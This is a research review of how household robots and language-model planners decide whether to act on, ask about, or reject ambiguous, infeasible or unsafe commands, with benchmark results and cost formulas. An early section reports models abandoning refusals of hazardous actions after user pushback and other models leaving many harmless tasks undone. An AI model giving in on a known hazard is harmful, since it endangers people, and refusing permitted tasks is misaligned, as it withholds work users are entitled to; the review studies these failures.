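| One destination (34) | Go | 31 | 33 |
| Several destinations (61) | Go | 44 | 57 |
| Ambiguous (41) | Ask | 36 | 32 |
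| Object absent (40) | Reject | 33 | 27 |
| Conflict with the map (30) | Reject | 29 | 26 |
| All (206) | | 173 | 175 |

The gate handled 13 more faulty commands correctly but stopped 15 more clear ones. More than half of the commands in this test are faulty, so the gate would look worse in an ordinary home, where a smaller share would be. However, a trip to the wrong room may be worse than a needless question.

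Detecting missing objects may not require a risk score. The crudest planner in the study gave up if it found no known type of object in the command, and it also got 33 of the 40 commands about absent objects right.

### Common mistakes and dangerous ones

The most common mistake depends on whether the system is instructed to sort commands. Ordinary planners mostly treat faulty commands as clear, while systems that sort commands often treat clear ones as faulty. The TRUST-NAV gate stopped clear commands in 20 of its 33 errors, and GPT-4o did so in 40 of its 55 errors in the SafeGate test. SafeGate itself is an exception, because most of its errors were failures to ask about ambiguous commands.

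It is harder to find out how often systems confuse ambiguous commands with infeasible ones, because neither the CLARA nor the TRUST-NAV results show which wrong label or response the system chose. The mistake usually does little harm. The user answers a pointless question or has to repeat a request that the robot could have carried out.

The most dangerous mistake is to treat an unsafe command as clear. The next most dangerous is to ask for permission to carry it out, which matters most for models that usually notice the hazard. In Alt's tests, 41% of all hazardous actions came after the model had first declined. For Claude Fable 5.2, 116 of 152 hazardous actions did. When it controlled the robot, it obeyed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 attempts but gave in to pushback in another 54. The two GPT models never gave in during 1,131 attempts with pushback, but they left about a fifth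 to a quarter of the harmless tasks undone.

Better recognition alone wouldn't solve this problem, because the model has often identified the hazard before it drops its refusal. Alt proposes rules for who may override a refusal and what they have to say, such as a statement acknowledging the specific hazard. Under such a rule, "the fridge is fine" would not be enough, because it doesn't show that the operator knows about the Salmonella.

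## When do robots ask about commands that are already clear?

A robot that checks its commands can over-clarify, meaning it asks about commands that are already clear. This is less dangerous than obeying an unsafe command, but most household commands are probably clear, so even a modest rate of needless questions would interrupt people several times a day.

### Where needless questions come from

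Robots ask some unnecessary questions because they ignore what the user has just said. If someone asks for the white cup and then says "put the cup on the table", the robot shouldn't ask which cup. *LHAW* (2026), a test of software agents on long tasks, flags questions about information the user has already given, as well as repeated questions. AmbiK can't detect when a robot ignores earlier information, because it labels a command as ambiguous regardless of what was said before it.

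Other needless questions come from ignoring the scene, such as asking which table to use in a room with one table. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 tasks for smart-home assistants, marks a question as wrong if the conversation or the known state of the home already answers it. Its ambiguous requests include complaints like "the dining room feels like a steamer". Twelve of the 13 models handled these requests better when they could query the home's devices than when they had to answer from a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 61.3% to 91.3%. The score also counts other errors, such as acting on too little information, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from fewer needless questions.

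A robot can also question common sense, for instance by asking whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

Finally, the model may be confused by something people find clear. For example, GPT-3.5's bias towards certain answer letters helped make KnowNo ask more often. In the earlier saltshaker example, the 2023 method *CLARA* asked the user where to look instead of continuing to search, a weakness noted in the paper's limitations section. Such questions are awkward for the user, who has nothing to clarify and may not be able to tell what the robot failed to understand.

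The number of questions also depends on the model. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three open models were given the same prompt. Mistral averaged six questions, Qwen four and Gemma two. Most of these questions were about how a plan fitted the person's goals, so the averages don't show how many were unnecessary. Wu and colleagues write that two earlier studies both found that robots tend to ask too many clarifying questions.

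### Why success rates hide the error

Some methods asked about nearly everything on AmbiK, and LLaVA-Video called four in five clear Ambi3D commands ambiguous. A robot that asks before every action can still have a high success rate, because it will rarely choose the wrong action if the user answers every question correctly. A test without clear commands, like the one behind the prompting results on RoboAbstention, won't reveal the problem either.

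The robot trials in *CLARA* show that a robot's success rate can diverge from its selectivity, meaning how well it limits its questions to unclear commands. The trials covered 18 handover commands, six of them ambiguous. The gain in the table is the rise in success rate on ambiguous commands after the robot asks its question.

| Model running CLARA | Gain from asking | F1 for asking |
|---|---|---|
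| GPT-3.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| InstructGPT | 0.28 | 0.83 |

GPT-3.5 had the larger gain, but it asked more questions about both ambiguous and unambiguous commands. The exact numbers of questions aren't published, but they can be inferred from the F1 scores if each command ran once. A score of 0.75 is possible only if the robot asked about all six ambiguous commands and four unambiguous ones, and 0.83 only if it asked about five ambiguous commands and one unambiguous one. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have caught one more ambiguous command and asked three more needless questions.

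This experiment is tiny, and one trial in 18 would produce about the same difference in gain. The trade-off also did not appear in a larger tabletop simulation with 60 ambiguous cases, where InstructGPT had both the larger gain (0.39 against 0.24) and the higher F1 (0.64 against 0.49). Asking more selectively therefore doesn't have to lower success.

Studies of text assistants have begun to report results for vague and clear tasks separately. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives the share of vague tasks on which a model asks a question and the share of clear tasks on which it answers directly. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training assistants to ask questions, reports that methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is needed. Robot studies could easily report results for vague and clear commands separately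 too.

### PACT: putting a price on questions

Another approach is to combine success and questions in one score. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, published in May, define Clarification Utility as

U = accuracy / (1 + ask rate),

where the ask rate is the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks one question per step scores 0.90 / 2 = 0.45. If it is right only 80% of the time but asks 0.2 questions per step, it scores 0.80 / 1.2 = 0.67.

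The tests of PACT used simulated homes with ten simulated people. In each hour of a 12-hour day, the robot watches someone begin an activity and must work out how to help without an explicit command. It can ask about the person's overall intention, the specific help they need, or both. The robot keeps a record of earlier days, which should make some later questions unnecessary.

He and colleagues compared eight ways for robots to decide when to ask a question, and also tested robots that never ask. Asking generally made the robots more helpful, but more questions didn't always mean higher accuracy. A prompt with two examples, one that called for a question and one that didn't, produced high accuracy but the most questions. A prompt without examples also led to frequent questions, but with lower accuracy.

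Two trained methods had a better balance. One used reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for a wrong act and a small one for a needless question. The other weighed the burden of interrupting the person against the harm of an error. Both often asked a lot at first and less as the record grew. The simulated people always answered correctly, so the experiment probably overstates how much asking helps.

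Oddly, the score can also favor guessing over asking. A robot that never asks and is right 55% of the time scores 0.55, while one that asks a question at every step and is always right scores only 0.50. An extra question raises the score only if it raises the chance of success by more than the current score. If the robot that scores 0.67 faces two equally likely cups, asking would raise its chance of picking the right one from 50% to 100%, but that gain of 0.50 is less than 0.67, so the question would lower its score.

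That may be reasonable for cups, but the score would be the same if one of them held boiling water, because each step counts only as right or wrong, however much harm a mistake does. Derner instead assigns a penalty of 5 for acting on an ambiguous command and 1 for asking about a clear one, so a robot choosing between acting and asking should ask whenever the chance that the command is ambiguous exceeds one in six.

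He et al. acknowledge that their score, Clarification Utility, penalizes every question equally. It also doesn't distinguish needless questions from necessary ones. The score is therefore most useful for comparing methods on tasks where mistakes do little harm and are about equally bad.

Telling a model the cost of a question may not change how often it asks. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, September 2026) tested six open vision-language models on simulated robots that had already failed in the middle of a task, not on checking commands beforehand. The prompt stated that a question cost 1, 3, 6 or 10 times as much as a retry. Given how poorly the models diagnosed failed grasps, the best policy was to ask at the two lower costs and act at the two higher ones. Three models asked every time at every cost. InternVL3's ask rate fell from 97% to 77%, and Llama's stayed between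 19% and 29%. Cosmos-Reason2 responded strongly to the wording of the prompt but not to the stated cost. Four of the models were right 70% to 81% of the time when they asked, close to the 80% reliability of the simulated person who answered, so their success mostly reflected that person's knowledge. All six models are small, and larger ones may respond better to stated costs.

### Giving up on a search too early

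A robot can make a similar mistake by declining a command it could have carried out. Su, Wang and colleagues studied this in navigation in *VLN-NF* (April 2026). They took instructions for simulated buildings, such as going to the laundry room and turning off the exhaust fan, and replaced the object with one that wasn't there. The altered instruction was to go and sit on a stool. The agent could answer "not found", but only a search of the room could justify that answer.

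Adding the new answer to an existing navigation agent, DUET, made it tend to give up too soon. Su and colleagues attribute this to DUET's training, in which it learned to imitate example searches. There are many sensible ways to search a room, and the examples don't mark when a search is complete.

The proposed remedy, ROAM, separates travelling from searching. A trained navigator first takes the robot to the right room. A language model then chooses where to look next, using descriptions of the scene, the objects detected so far, and an estimate of how far the robot could move in each direction before meeting an obstacle. That estimate steers the robot towards larger unsearched areas. ROAM may answer "not found" only after it has searched enough to satisfy a set rule, or has run out of time or places to search.

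The main measure, REV-SPL, gives the agent credit only if it reaches the right room and correctly decides whether the object is there. The amount of credit depends on the share of the room's objects the agent saw and on the length of its search. The agent loses half the credit if its search is half or twice as long as the reference search.

| Agent | Objects in the room seen | Right room and right decision | REV-SPL |
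|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with "not found" added | 69.5% | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 82.8% | 41.4% | 5.6% |

ROAM searched more thoroughly with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 and decided correctly somewhat more often, but its searches were more than twice as long, which lowered its REV-SPL. A user might well prefer the slower robot to one that wrongly says the stool doesn't exist.

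Half of the test instructions were feasible, so Su and colleagues could check when ROAM wrongly reported that an object was missing. In 55.7% of these errors, the robot had failed to reach the right room. Another 31.0% came from failures to recognize the object, and 13.3% from how the robot searched. They don't report how often such errors occurred, for ROAM or for DUET, so the evidence that DUET gives up too early is mostly indirect. The share of objects seen is an imperfect guide, because an agent that finds its target quickly has no reason to look at the rest of the room. Since most of ROAM's errors came from not reaching the right room, a simple safeguard could be to block "not found" until the robot has confirmed that it is there.

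### How do people react to the questions?

A robot's question is a bigger problem the more people mind it. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people mind with 18 participants, aged 19 to 33, who tidied objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. In one round, the robot asked about the objects as people handled them, for example whose cup it was. In another, it saved its questions until the tidying was finished. In a third, it asked nothing and people chose what to tell it. In the rounds with questions, the robot could ask up to three per object, or 15 per round.

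| Rating from 1 to 7 (higher is worse) | Questions during the task | Questions afterward | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Need to recall what they had been doing | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| Effort of working out what the robot didn't know | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 |

People felt more interrupted when the questions came during the task than when they came afterward. The effect was moderate (r = 0.47, p = 0.046), but the test across all three rounds wasn't significant (p = 0.096), so the evidence is tentative. The benefit of asking during the task was clearer. People had much less need to recall what they had been doing (r = 0.68), and 11 of the 18 ranked questions during the task first, while five preferred to answer afterward and two preferred no questions.

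These results are mildly encouraging for robots that ask questions, but they don't show how people react to too many. Hu and colleagues varied when the robot asked questions and who started the exchange, but didn't compare a few questions with many. Their questionnaire didn't cover trust, and they measured burdens with ratings rather than minutes lost. The robot also skipped questions about facts it had already learned, so people were mostly supplying information it lacked. They would probably be less patient with a robot that asked which cup they meant when there was only one. Even among the useful questions, one participant thought only a few of the objects were worth asking about.

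Some participants wanted to finish what they were doing before answering. A robot can wait for answers that will still be useful later, such as who owns a cup, but it can't wait if it has to move a cup now and doesn't know which one.

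## When should a robot pick a default instead of asking about a preference?

Some commands leave only the user's preferences unspecified. "Make me a coffee" doesn't say which mug to use or how strong the coffee should be, and "put the socks away" doesn't say which drawer. Planners usually guess in such cases, as they did with RoboAbstention's preference commands, but researchers disagree about whether guessing is a mistake.

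Ivanova and colleagues expect the robot to ask every time, because people's preferences vary and are hard to predict. Derner thinks a sensible assistant would pick one without asking when the pieces of tableware are interchangeable. The two cases are hard to separate, because mugs that are interchangeable to one person may not be to another.

AmbiK's labels also don't account for earlier sessions with the same user. A robot can't know on its first day whether someone prefers the ceramic mug or the glass one, but after making that person a hundred coffees, it shouldn't need to ask.

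### Comparing a guess with a question

Both positions follow from one rule: ask when the expected cost of the best guess is higher than the cost of a question. If p is the probability that the best guess is right, C is the cost of a wrong choice and q is the cost of a question, the robot should ask when

(1 − p) × C > q.

Suppose the penalty is 4 for choosing the wrong mug and 1 for asking a question. If the robot estimates a 70% chance that the user wants the ceramic mug, guessing has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it should ask. If the user's past choices raise that estimate to 90%, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so it should choose the ceramic mug without asking. At 75%, guessing and asking have the same expected penalty.

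When a new user could want either of two mugs, the robot can be only 50% sure which one to pick. Guessing then carries a penalty of 2, so the robot should ask, as AmbiK requires. If the mugs are identical, a wrong choice carries no penalty, so the robot should pick one without asking, however unsure it is, as Derner recommends.

How much harm a wrong choice does depends heavily on whether the user can undo it. Swapping a mug takes a few seconds, but nobody can recover a letter that the robot has shredded while clearing old post off the table. If losing a letter is 100 times as bad as having to answer a question, the robot has to be more than 99% sure the letter is unwanted before it shreds it without asking. It can often avoid the question by choosing a default that is easy to undo, such as putting letters it is unsure about in a box.

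Derner's version of the rule also counts the expected cost of the decision that follows the answer. Asking is worthwhile only if that cost plus the cost of the question is lower than the cost of deciding now. If the robot misunderstands one answer in 20 and brings the wrong mug, asking costs 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2, the same as guessing with a 70% chance of being right.

The penalty values are the weak point. Derner describes his as a preference rather than an estimate, and a wrong mug that warrants a penalty of 4 for one person may warrant none for another.

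### Which details does the user care about?

A robot can seldom tell from a command which details the user doesn't care about. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) describes a web interface that asks the user before the robot starts. The user writes the task in ordinary language, then as a list of steps. The software removes any step that the robot could work out from the others. For example, "deliver the ibuprofen to the doctor" already implies picking it up and finding the doctor. The user can restore any removed step that matters to them. For each remaining step, they indicate whether they care about the action itself or only its result, and mark which steps can happen in any order. The robot can then decide the details the user left open.

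Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people to write instructions for a hospital robot. Among those who chose their own task, the average list shrank from 5.9 steps to 3.2, but 40% of them restored at least one step that software had removed. A step that looks redundant to a planner may therefore still reflect a preference. One person in the other group, whose task was set for them, wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me".

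After Li and Porfirio moved objects around, the robot's plans for the self-chosen tasks were 17% shorter with the refined instructions than with the original ones. Working through five screens would be too much effort for one cup of coffee, but it might be worthwhile for a chore the robot repeats every week.

### Learning preferences so that questions become rarer

A robot can also raise its confidence by learning what the user likes. *TidyBot* (2023) describes an early example, a robot that puts away household objects. The user types a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model turns these into a general rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The rules gave the correct place for 91.2% of new objects in a text benchmark, and the real robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. But a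 few examples can fit several rules, and the robot doesn't ask which one the user means. The purple shirts might be in the closet because they are the good ones, rather than because they are dark.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested a method on AmbiK's preference commands that does ask the user. It searches example tasks for qualities that distinguish the options, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks which the user prefers when it can't yet tell. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." In simulation, it could ask up to ten questions. The table shows how often the chosen action matched the user's preference.

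| Test | No preference information | TidyBot's method | Rules from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK kitchen commands | 50.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Fetching drinks, fruit and other items | 30.8% | 31.0% | 67.1% |
| Putting household objects away | 28.0% | 35.5% | 47.8% |

With the penalties assumed in the mug example, guessing is better than asking only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. By that standard, a robot with the learned rules could usually act on the AmbiK commands but should still ask about most of the others. These success rates are averages, though, and a robot has to estimate its confidence in each choice. Each test also used only one invented set of preferences.

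Results with real people were more mixed. In a study with 30 participants, the rules matched their choices 84.0% of the time on familiar kinds of decision, compared with 69.5% for a method that kept the raw conversation. On unfamiliar kinds, the two methods were about equal, at 87.3% and 85.3%.

Planners can also learn what to ask. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) tested planners on breakfast tasks for 16 simulated people, each with about 14 preferences, such as oat milk or an omelette cooked in olive oil. Ordinary language models asked too few questions and often didn't follow the answers. Patel and colleagues trained one with a second model that knew the person's preferences and showed the first what to do next. When the two disagreed, the first model proposed a question that might have revealed the right action. The question went into the training data only if it made that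 action sufficiently more likely. This training discourages questions whose answers wouldn't change what the robot does. With new users, the trained model satisfied preferences at a rate 6.1% higher than the best untrained method.

A robot that has learned a preference has to remember it. In *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the planner for a real robot arm stores each user's lasting preferences in a written profile and is supposed to leave out temporary requests. A user mentioned how they liked their sandwiches, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then said only "Make me a sandwich." All 24 of the robot's subtasks matched the preference, the same number as when the command stated it. The robot also declined to serve lunch to a vegetarian after it lifted a lid and found meat where it remembered a carrot. A dietary rule is more a constraint than a taste, so a robot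 should require much more confidence before guessing about one.

### Choosing a good moment to ask

The cost of a question isn't fixed either. A second question ten seconds after the first is more annoying than one an hour later. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, build this into a robot that helps someone cook. Immediately after a question, the cost of interrupting is at its maximum. It then falls in a straight line until it reaches a minimum:

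cost = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × t / T,

where t is the time since the last question and T is the time the cost takes to reach C_min, where it stays.

The robot asks when its uncertainty about the dish is higher than this cost. It measures uncertainty by entropy, adjusted for the number of possible dishes so that the score is 0 if the robot is certain and 1 if every dish is equally likely.

Suppose the penalty for asking a question falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 over the ten cooking steps after the robot's last question, and the robot may ask again once its uncertainty exceeds the penalty. The person could be making either of two sauces. If one sauce has a 70% probability, the uncertainty is 0.88, and the robot may ask after two steps. If one has a 90% probability, the uncertainty is 0.47, and the robot has to wait seven steps. By then, the person may have shown which sauce they are making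 by picking up a tomato.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per session. With a small language model, asking questions reduced the number of unnecessary steps from 4.90 to 4.10. The robot therefore asked about 2.4 questions for each step it saved, which is worthwhile only if an unnecessary step is worse than that many questions. With a larger model, the number of unnecessary steps fell to 3.12, but some of that drop may be due to the better model rather than the questions. Ghose and colleagues compared asking with not asking, so their results don't show whether a falling penalty for questions works better than a fixed one. The formula also leaves out how bad a mistake would be, so when both options are equally likely, a choice between red and white sauce gets the same score as a choice between a sauce with peanuts and one without.

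### When the memory is wrong

People's tastes change, so a robot that relies on remembered preferences may act on outdated ones. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, using 40 simulated users and fetching and tidying tasks described in text. The robot could ask before acting, receive a correction after a mistake, or both, and it stored what it learned as notes about each user. Partway through, the users' tastes changed and the robot had another chance to learn. The table shows how often it was right afterwards, using only its notes.

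| What the robot learned from | Original tastes | Changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after mistakes | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the preference changed, the robot that learned only from questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes still listed the old favourite, so it kept serving that without asking. In a separate shopping test, the same design recovered better but still did worse than the two designs that learned from corrections.

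A robot that relied on corrections alone did almost as well as one that also asked questions, which supports guessing when mistakes do little harm. But the corrections-only robot made more mistakes early on, so it would be a poor choice for sorting letters.

Some changes are temporary. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, studied a similar problem involving where people leave things rather than what they like. In their simulated homes, a resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again. When each illness began, robots that kept a full record of where they had seen each object found a smaller share of objects in the first room they checked, but the drop was about half as large the second time. Robots that kept only written summaries did about as badly both times. Their notes recorded that a glass had moved to the bedroom,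 but never that anyone was ill. This part of the test covered only three homes.

The full record is also more intrusive, because it names the residents who were in each room. A record that shows a glass by the bed every afternoon for ten days, with its owner in the room, amounts to a health record. Deleting such data would protect the resident but make the robot less useful. When Wang and Srivastava deleted the sightings from the first illness, the simplest method lost all of its improvement and the others lost part of theirs.

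A robot that serves several people needs a set of preferences for each of them. In another of the CarryOn tests, the robot packed items for activities such as a run or a trip to the gym. It got 16 of 16 subtasks right with one user's profile stored and 16 of 18 with two. It may sometimes have mixed up the profiles, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Separate profiles don't help when preferences conflict. If one person wants the shared towels in the bathroom and another wants them in the hall, the robot can't find the right answer in either profile.

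Perhaps the most serious objection to picking a default is that people don't correct a choice they don't know about. Someone may never learn that the robot cooked their omelette in butter, or may notice and say nothing. The learning methods mostly assume more cooperative users. Liang and colleagues simulate users who correct mistakes, and Hyk and Saisubramanian assume the user accepts or rejects every choice.

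The cost rule can favor asking instead of guessing when the user doesn't report mistakes. Suppose the robot is 80% sure which mug someone wants, and guessing has an expected cost of 0.8, compared with 1 for asking. If the user speaks up about a wrong mug, the mistake happens once. If they put up with it, the robot repeats it every morning, and the expected cost of guessing over 30 mornings is 30 × 0.8 = 24, compared with 1 for asking on the first day. The robot should therefore be more willing to ask about a choice it will make many times, especially one the user can't easily see. It can also say what it is doing, as in "I'm using the ceramic mug," which lets the user object but doesn't require an answer.

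## Who decides that a command is ambiguous, and how far do people agree?

The team that builds a dataset usually decides which of its commands are ambiguous, often starting from commands that a language model wrote. Outsiders agree with most of these labels. When Derner labelled 80 of AmbiK's kitchen commands without seeing the intended answers, his labels matched the dataset's on 70, even though a review had already removed the more doubtful commands. A planner that shared his judgement exactly would score 87.5% on those 80 commands, so a gap of a few points between two methods may come from the labels rather than the planners.

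### How the main datasets got their labels

| Dataset | Where the commands came from | How they got their labels |
|---|---|---|
| SaGC | GPT-3.5 wrote each one to fit a chosen label | Four people accepted, relabelled or discarded them |
| AmbiK | Mistral wrote the clear version, ChatGPT the ambiguous one | Three team members reviewed them |
| Ambi3D | Converted questions, model-written commands and expert-written ones | Three annotators labelled each, and only unanimous ones stayed |
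| RoboAbstention | A program filled in templates | Fixed rules, applied to a VLM's description of the image |
| AbstainEQA survey | 50 volunteers wrote questions | Two annotators tried to answer, and a senior expert settled conflicts |
| AbstainEQA benchmark | Annotators wrote each question to fit a type of problem | Two more annotators reviewed them |

Park and colleagues, who introduced the SaGC dataset with *CLARA*, had GPT-3.5 write commands to fit each label, using a different prompt for each one. The four people who checked the results started from the intended label, which probably made it easier to accept than to question.

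Park and colleagues concede that the dataset may be biased because GPT-3.5 wrote it. They expect the effect to be small, since GPT-3.5 did not score best on it. But if GPT-3.5 tends to use certain words in infeasible commands, any model can use those words as a cue. The small text classifier that did well on familiar robots and failed on a new one may have relied on them.

Whether one of the failures they list is really a failure depends on how ambiguity is defined. The command "Cook something delicious for me" was labeled ambiguous, but CLARA's uncertainty score was 1.22, just under the threshold of 1.24, so the planner went ahead with bacon and bread. Ivanova and colleagues use nearly the same request to criticize SaGC, arguing that many dishes would satisfy it and the robot doesn't necessarily have to ask. By their reasoning, bacon and bread was a reasonable response.

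Ivanova and colleagues' own team reviewed AmbiK's commands against written guidelines, with over 95% agreement. How impressive that is depends on what the reviewers were judging. Two reviewers who each approve 97.5% of commands at random will agree on about 95% of them by chance. Kappa measures correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Reviewers who label commands at random have a kappa of 0. If reviewers each call half of the commands ambiguous and half clear, chance agreement is 50%, and 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.90.

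Agreement within a team also overstates agreement among users. AmbiK's reviewers shared rules under which a robot should ask about mugs but not about washing vegetables. People at home haven't read those rules, and they differ in how they speak. Wu and colleagues noticed in the survey behind AbstainEQA that older participants often phrased questions vaguely, while more educated participants tended to be more precise.

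Ding and colleagues used twelve annotators for Ambi3D, all of whom first had to pass a test on the guidelines. Keeping only unanimous commands removes careless errors, but also most of the borderline commands that a home robot will meet, such as "move the chair near the table" when one chair is at the table and another is a metre away. Suppose three annotators label each command, and each has a 97% chance of labelling an obvious one correctly. All three will agree on an obvious command about 91% of the time. On a borderline command that 60% of annotators would call ambiguous, they will agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). The remaining test is therefore easier than real use. Nearly a quarter of the borderline commands that remain will also have the label that only 40% of annotators would choose.

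Independent annotators did, however, find ambiguity that the writers had not intended. The model assigned to write ambiguous commands produced only 7,522 of Ambi3D's commands, but 11,601 were labelled ambiguous. All three annotators therefore found at least 4,079 of the other 14,559 commands (28%) ambiguous. Those commands had started as questions with known answers or as commands that experts meant to be clear. Converting questions into commands may have introduced some of the ambiguity, but a writer's intention evidently does not reliably predict whether readers will find a command ambiguous.

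In RoboAbstention, no person judged whether the commands were ambiguous. The study's four participants judged the models' replies. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in the scene description carries over into the labels. The effect depends on the mistake. If the VLM overlooks one of two bowls, the program writes no ambiguous command about bowls, so the benchmark is missing a case but has no wrong label as a result. If the VLM overlooks a mug and then proposes a mug as an absent object, the benchmark will penalize a planner for handing over a mug that is there.

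Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote these descriptions and was also one of the models tested. If it overlooks the same mug both times, its wrong answer will match the wrong label and be scored as correct. Any such advantage helped it little on commands with ambiguous referents, where it almost never abstained.

Wu and colleagues used one procedure for their survey and another for their benchmark. For the survey, two annotators independently tried to answer each of the 500 questions from the video. A question counted as unanswerable if both concluded that the video didn't contain the answer. If they disagreed, a senior expert decided whether the video lacked the information or an annotator had made a mistake. Questions the expert couldn't settle also counted as unanswerable, which can only raise the reported share of unanswerable questions, 32.4%.

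The benchmark's 1,636 unanswerable questions have no such tie-breaking rule, because their writers designed each one to be unanswerable. People who took the test disagreed most with the labels on questions of taste. When asked whether a painting was beautiful, they gave an answer about a quarter of the time.

### What outside checks found

Derner wanted to keep only the ambiguous AmbiK commands that would lead a sensible assistant to ask a question. He began with all 420 preference pairs, in which AmbiK always treats a question as the right response to the ambiguous command, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to draft a verdict on each command. In 217 pairs, the ambiguous command did not clearly pass. The review rejected 84 of these and marked 133 as borderline, including the 55 about interchangeable tableware. Some clear commands also failed, which left 182 pairs.

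More than half of the commands that AmbiK labels as needing a question from the robot therefore did not meet a stricter standard. A language model drafted the verdicts, and "borderline" may cover quite mild doubts, so this share isn't a measured error rate. It does suggest that many of the labels depend on how strict the standard is.

Derner took 40 of the surviving pairs and chose whether to act, ask or decline before seeing each label. He matched 34 of the 40 clear labels and 36 of the 40 ambiguous ones, or 70 of 80 overall. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 79% to 93%. It would presumably be lower for AmbiK as a whole, since he would have asked a question on only nine of the 55 excluded tableware commands.

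He agreed more often with other kinds of label, matching 119 of 123 on commands from two safety datasets and all 150 on his own infeasible commands. People probably agree more easily that a kitchen has no copper cup than that a robot asked for "a mug" should ask which one.

Derner changed no labels after the check, but he dropped eleven AmbiK pairs, for example because the clear command wasn't clear enough or the ambiguous one didn't make for a fair question. He also warns that some of the planners' apparent errors may come from labels that people could dispute. This warning applies to the 38 household commands that Gemma 4 unanimously classified as clear, contrary to their labels.

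People also misjudge whether their own commands are ambiguous. In *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues, 2023), 15 volunteers each saw 20 scenes, with six to eight objects on a desk in each, and wrote one command per scene for a robot arm. They were told to make the target uniquely identifiable, but an experienced annotator found 51 of the 300 commands (17%) ambiguous.

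That count uses a broad definition. Only 31 of the commands, about 10%, fitted several objects. In 24 cases, the volunteer had described the object wrongly, as when someone asks for the cat but there is only a toy dog. A few commands had both problems. Nishikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hatori and colleagues in which 21% of commands had several possible targets.

These rates come from people who were trying to be clear, so casual commands may well be ambiguous more often. However, only one annotator judged the commands, and another might have been less strict. Writer and reader probably differ because the writer already knows which bottle they mean and doesn't notice that the phrase fits two others.

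### When disagreement is the evidence

Language research suggests that disagreement between annotators can be a sign of ambiguity, though dataset builders usually treat it as noise and try to remove it. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs. For each pair, the task is to decide whether one sentence makes the other true, makes it false, or does neither. An ambiguous pair has several labels, each with a rewritten sentence that makes that reading explicit.

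In one pair, nine crowdworkers judged the claim that John and Anna are not a couple, given the statement that they are married. Five answered "neither" and four answered "false". When the statement said they were married to each other, all nine answered "false". When it said both were married, seven answered "neither".

On the ambiguous pairs, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.12 for the original sentences, barely better than chance, and 0.67 for the rewritten ones. The same nine people judged both versions, so carelessness can't explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues pointed out the ambiguity, an average of 93.7% of the judges accepted every true reading of a sentence as possible.

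They also accepted 46.7% of the decoys as possible readings. Each decoy was the original sentence translated into Yoruba and back, so some were fair paraphrases. Still, the result is a reason not to test whether a robot command is ambiguous by asking people if "the cup" could mean the small one at the back, because many will say yes even if they would never have thought of that reading themselves.

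Even experts have difficulty deciding which readings a sentence has. When four members of the research team labelled the same 50 pairs, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, depending on the label.

The equivalent test for a robot command is to show several people the command and the scene and ask each to choose an object. If some choose one mug and others choose another, the command probably has two natural readings. Similarly, the annotators in Wu and colleagues' survey tried to answer each question instead of judging whether it was ambiguous.

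Split choices do not always show that a command is ambiguous, since people will also spread their choices over three identical cups when any of them would do. People may also agree on the wrong object, as when nine people all reach for the nearest cup but the user meant another. If people disagree about whether the robot should ask, rather than about which object to take, the possible readings may be obvious, and people may differ only in how much they mind a question.

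### Alternatives to a yes-or-no label

The simplest change is to publish the annotators' individual answers. Ding and colleagues collected three labels for every Ambi3D command that reached annotation. If they kept the commands with a two-to-one split and recorded the votes, they would have a rough graded label without more annotation. AmbiK provides part of this information for preference commands about objects. It lists the objects a person would hesitate between, but not how many people would choose each one.

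Another option is to ask the person who gave the command. For their ambiguous commands, Nishikawa and colleagues instead had the annotator guess which object the volunteer meant, and they treated that guess as the correct answer. Their system completed 31% of those commands in simulation, which means only that it acted on the object the annotator chose.

In many datasets, a language model or a template produced the commands, so no speaker can be asked what a command meant. AmbiK includes a user intent for every pair, but that intent did not come from a real user.

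People often think their own ambiguous commands are clear, so it is more useful to ask the speaker which other objects they would accept. Several strangers could then each choose an object based only on the command and the scene. If they often chose one the speaker would reject, the robot should have asked for clarification. If the objects were identical cups, the robot would not need to ask, because the speaker would accept any of them.

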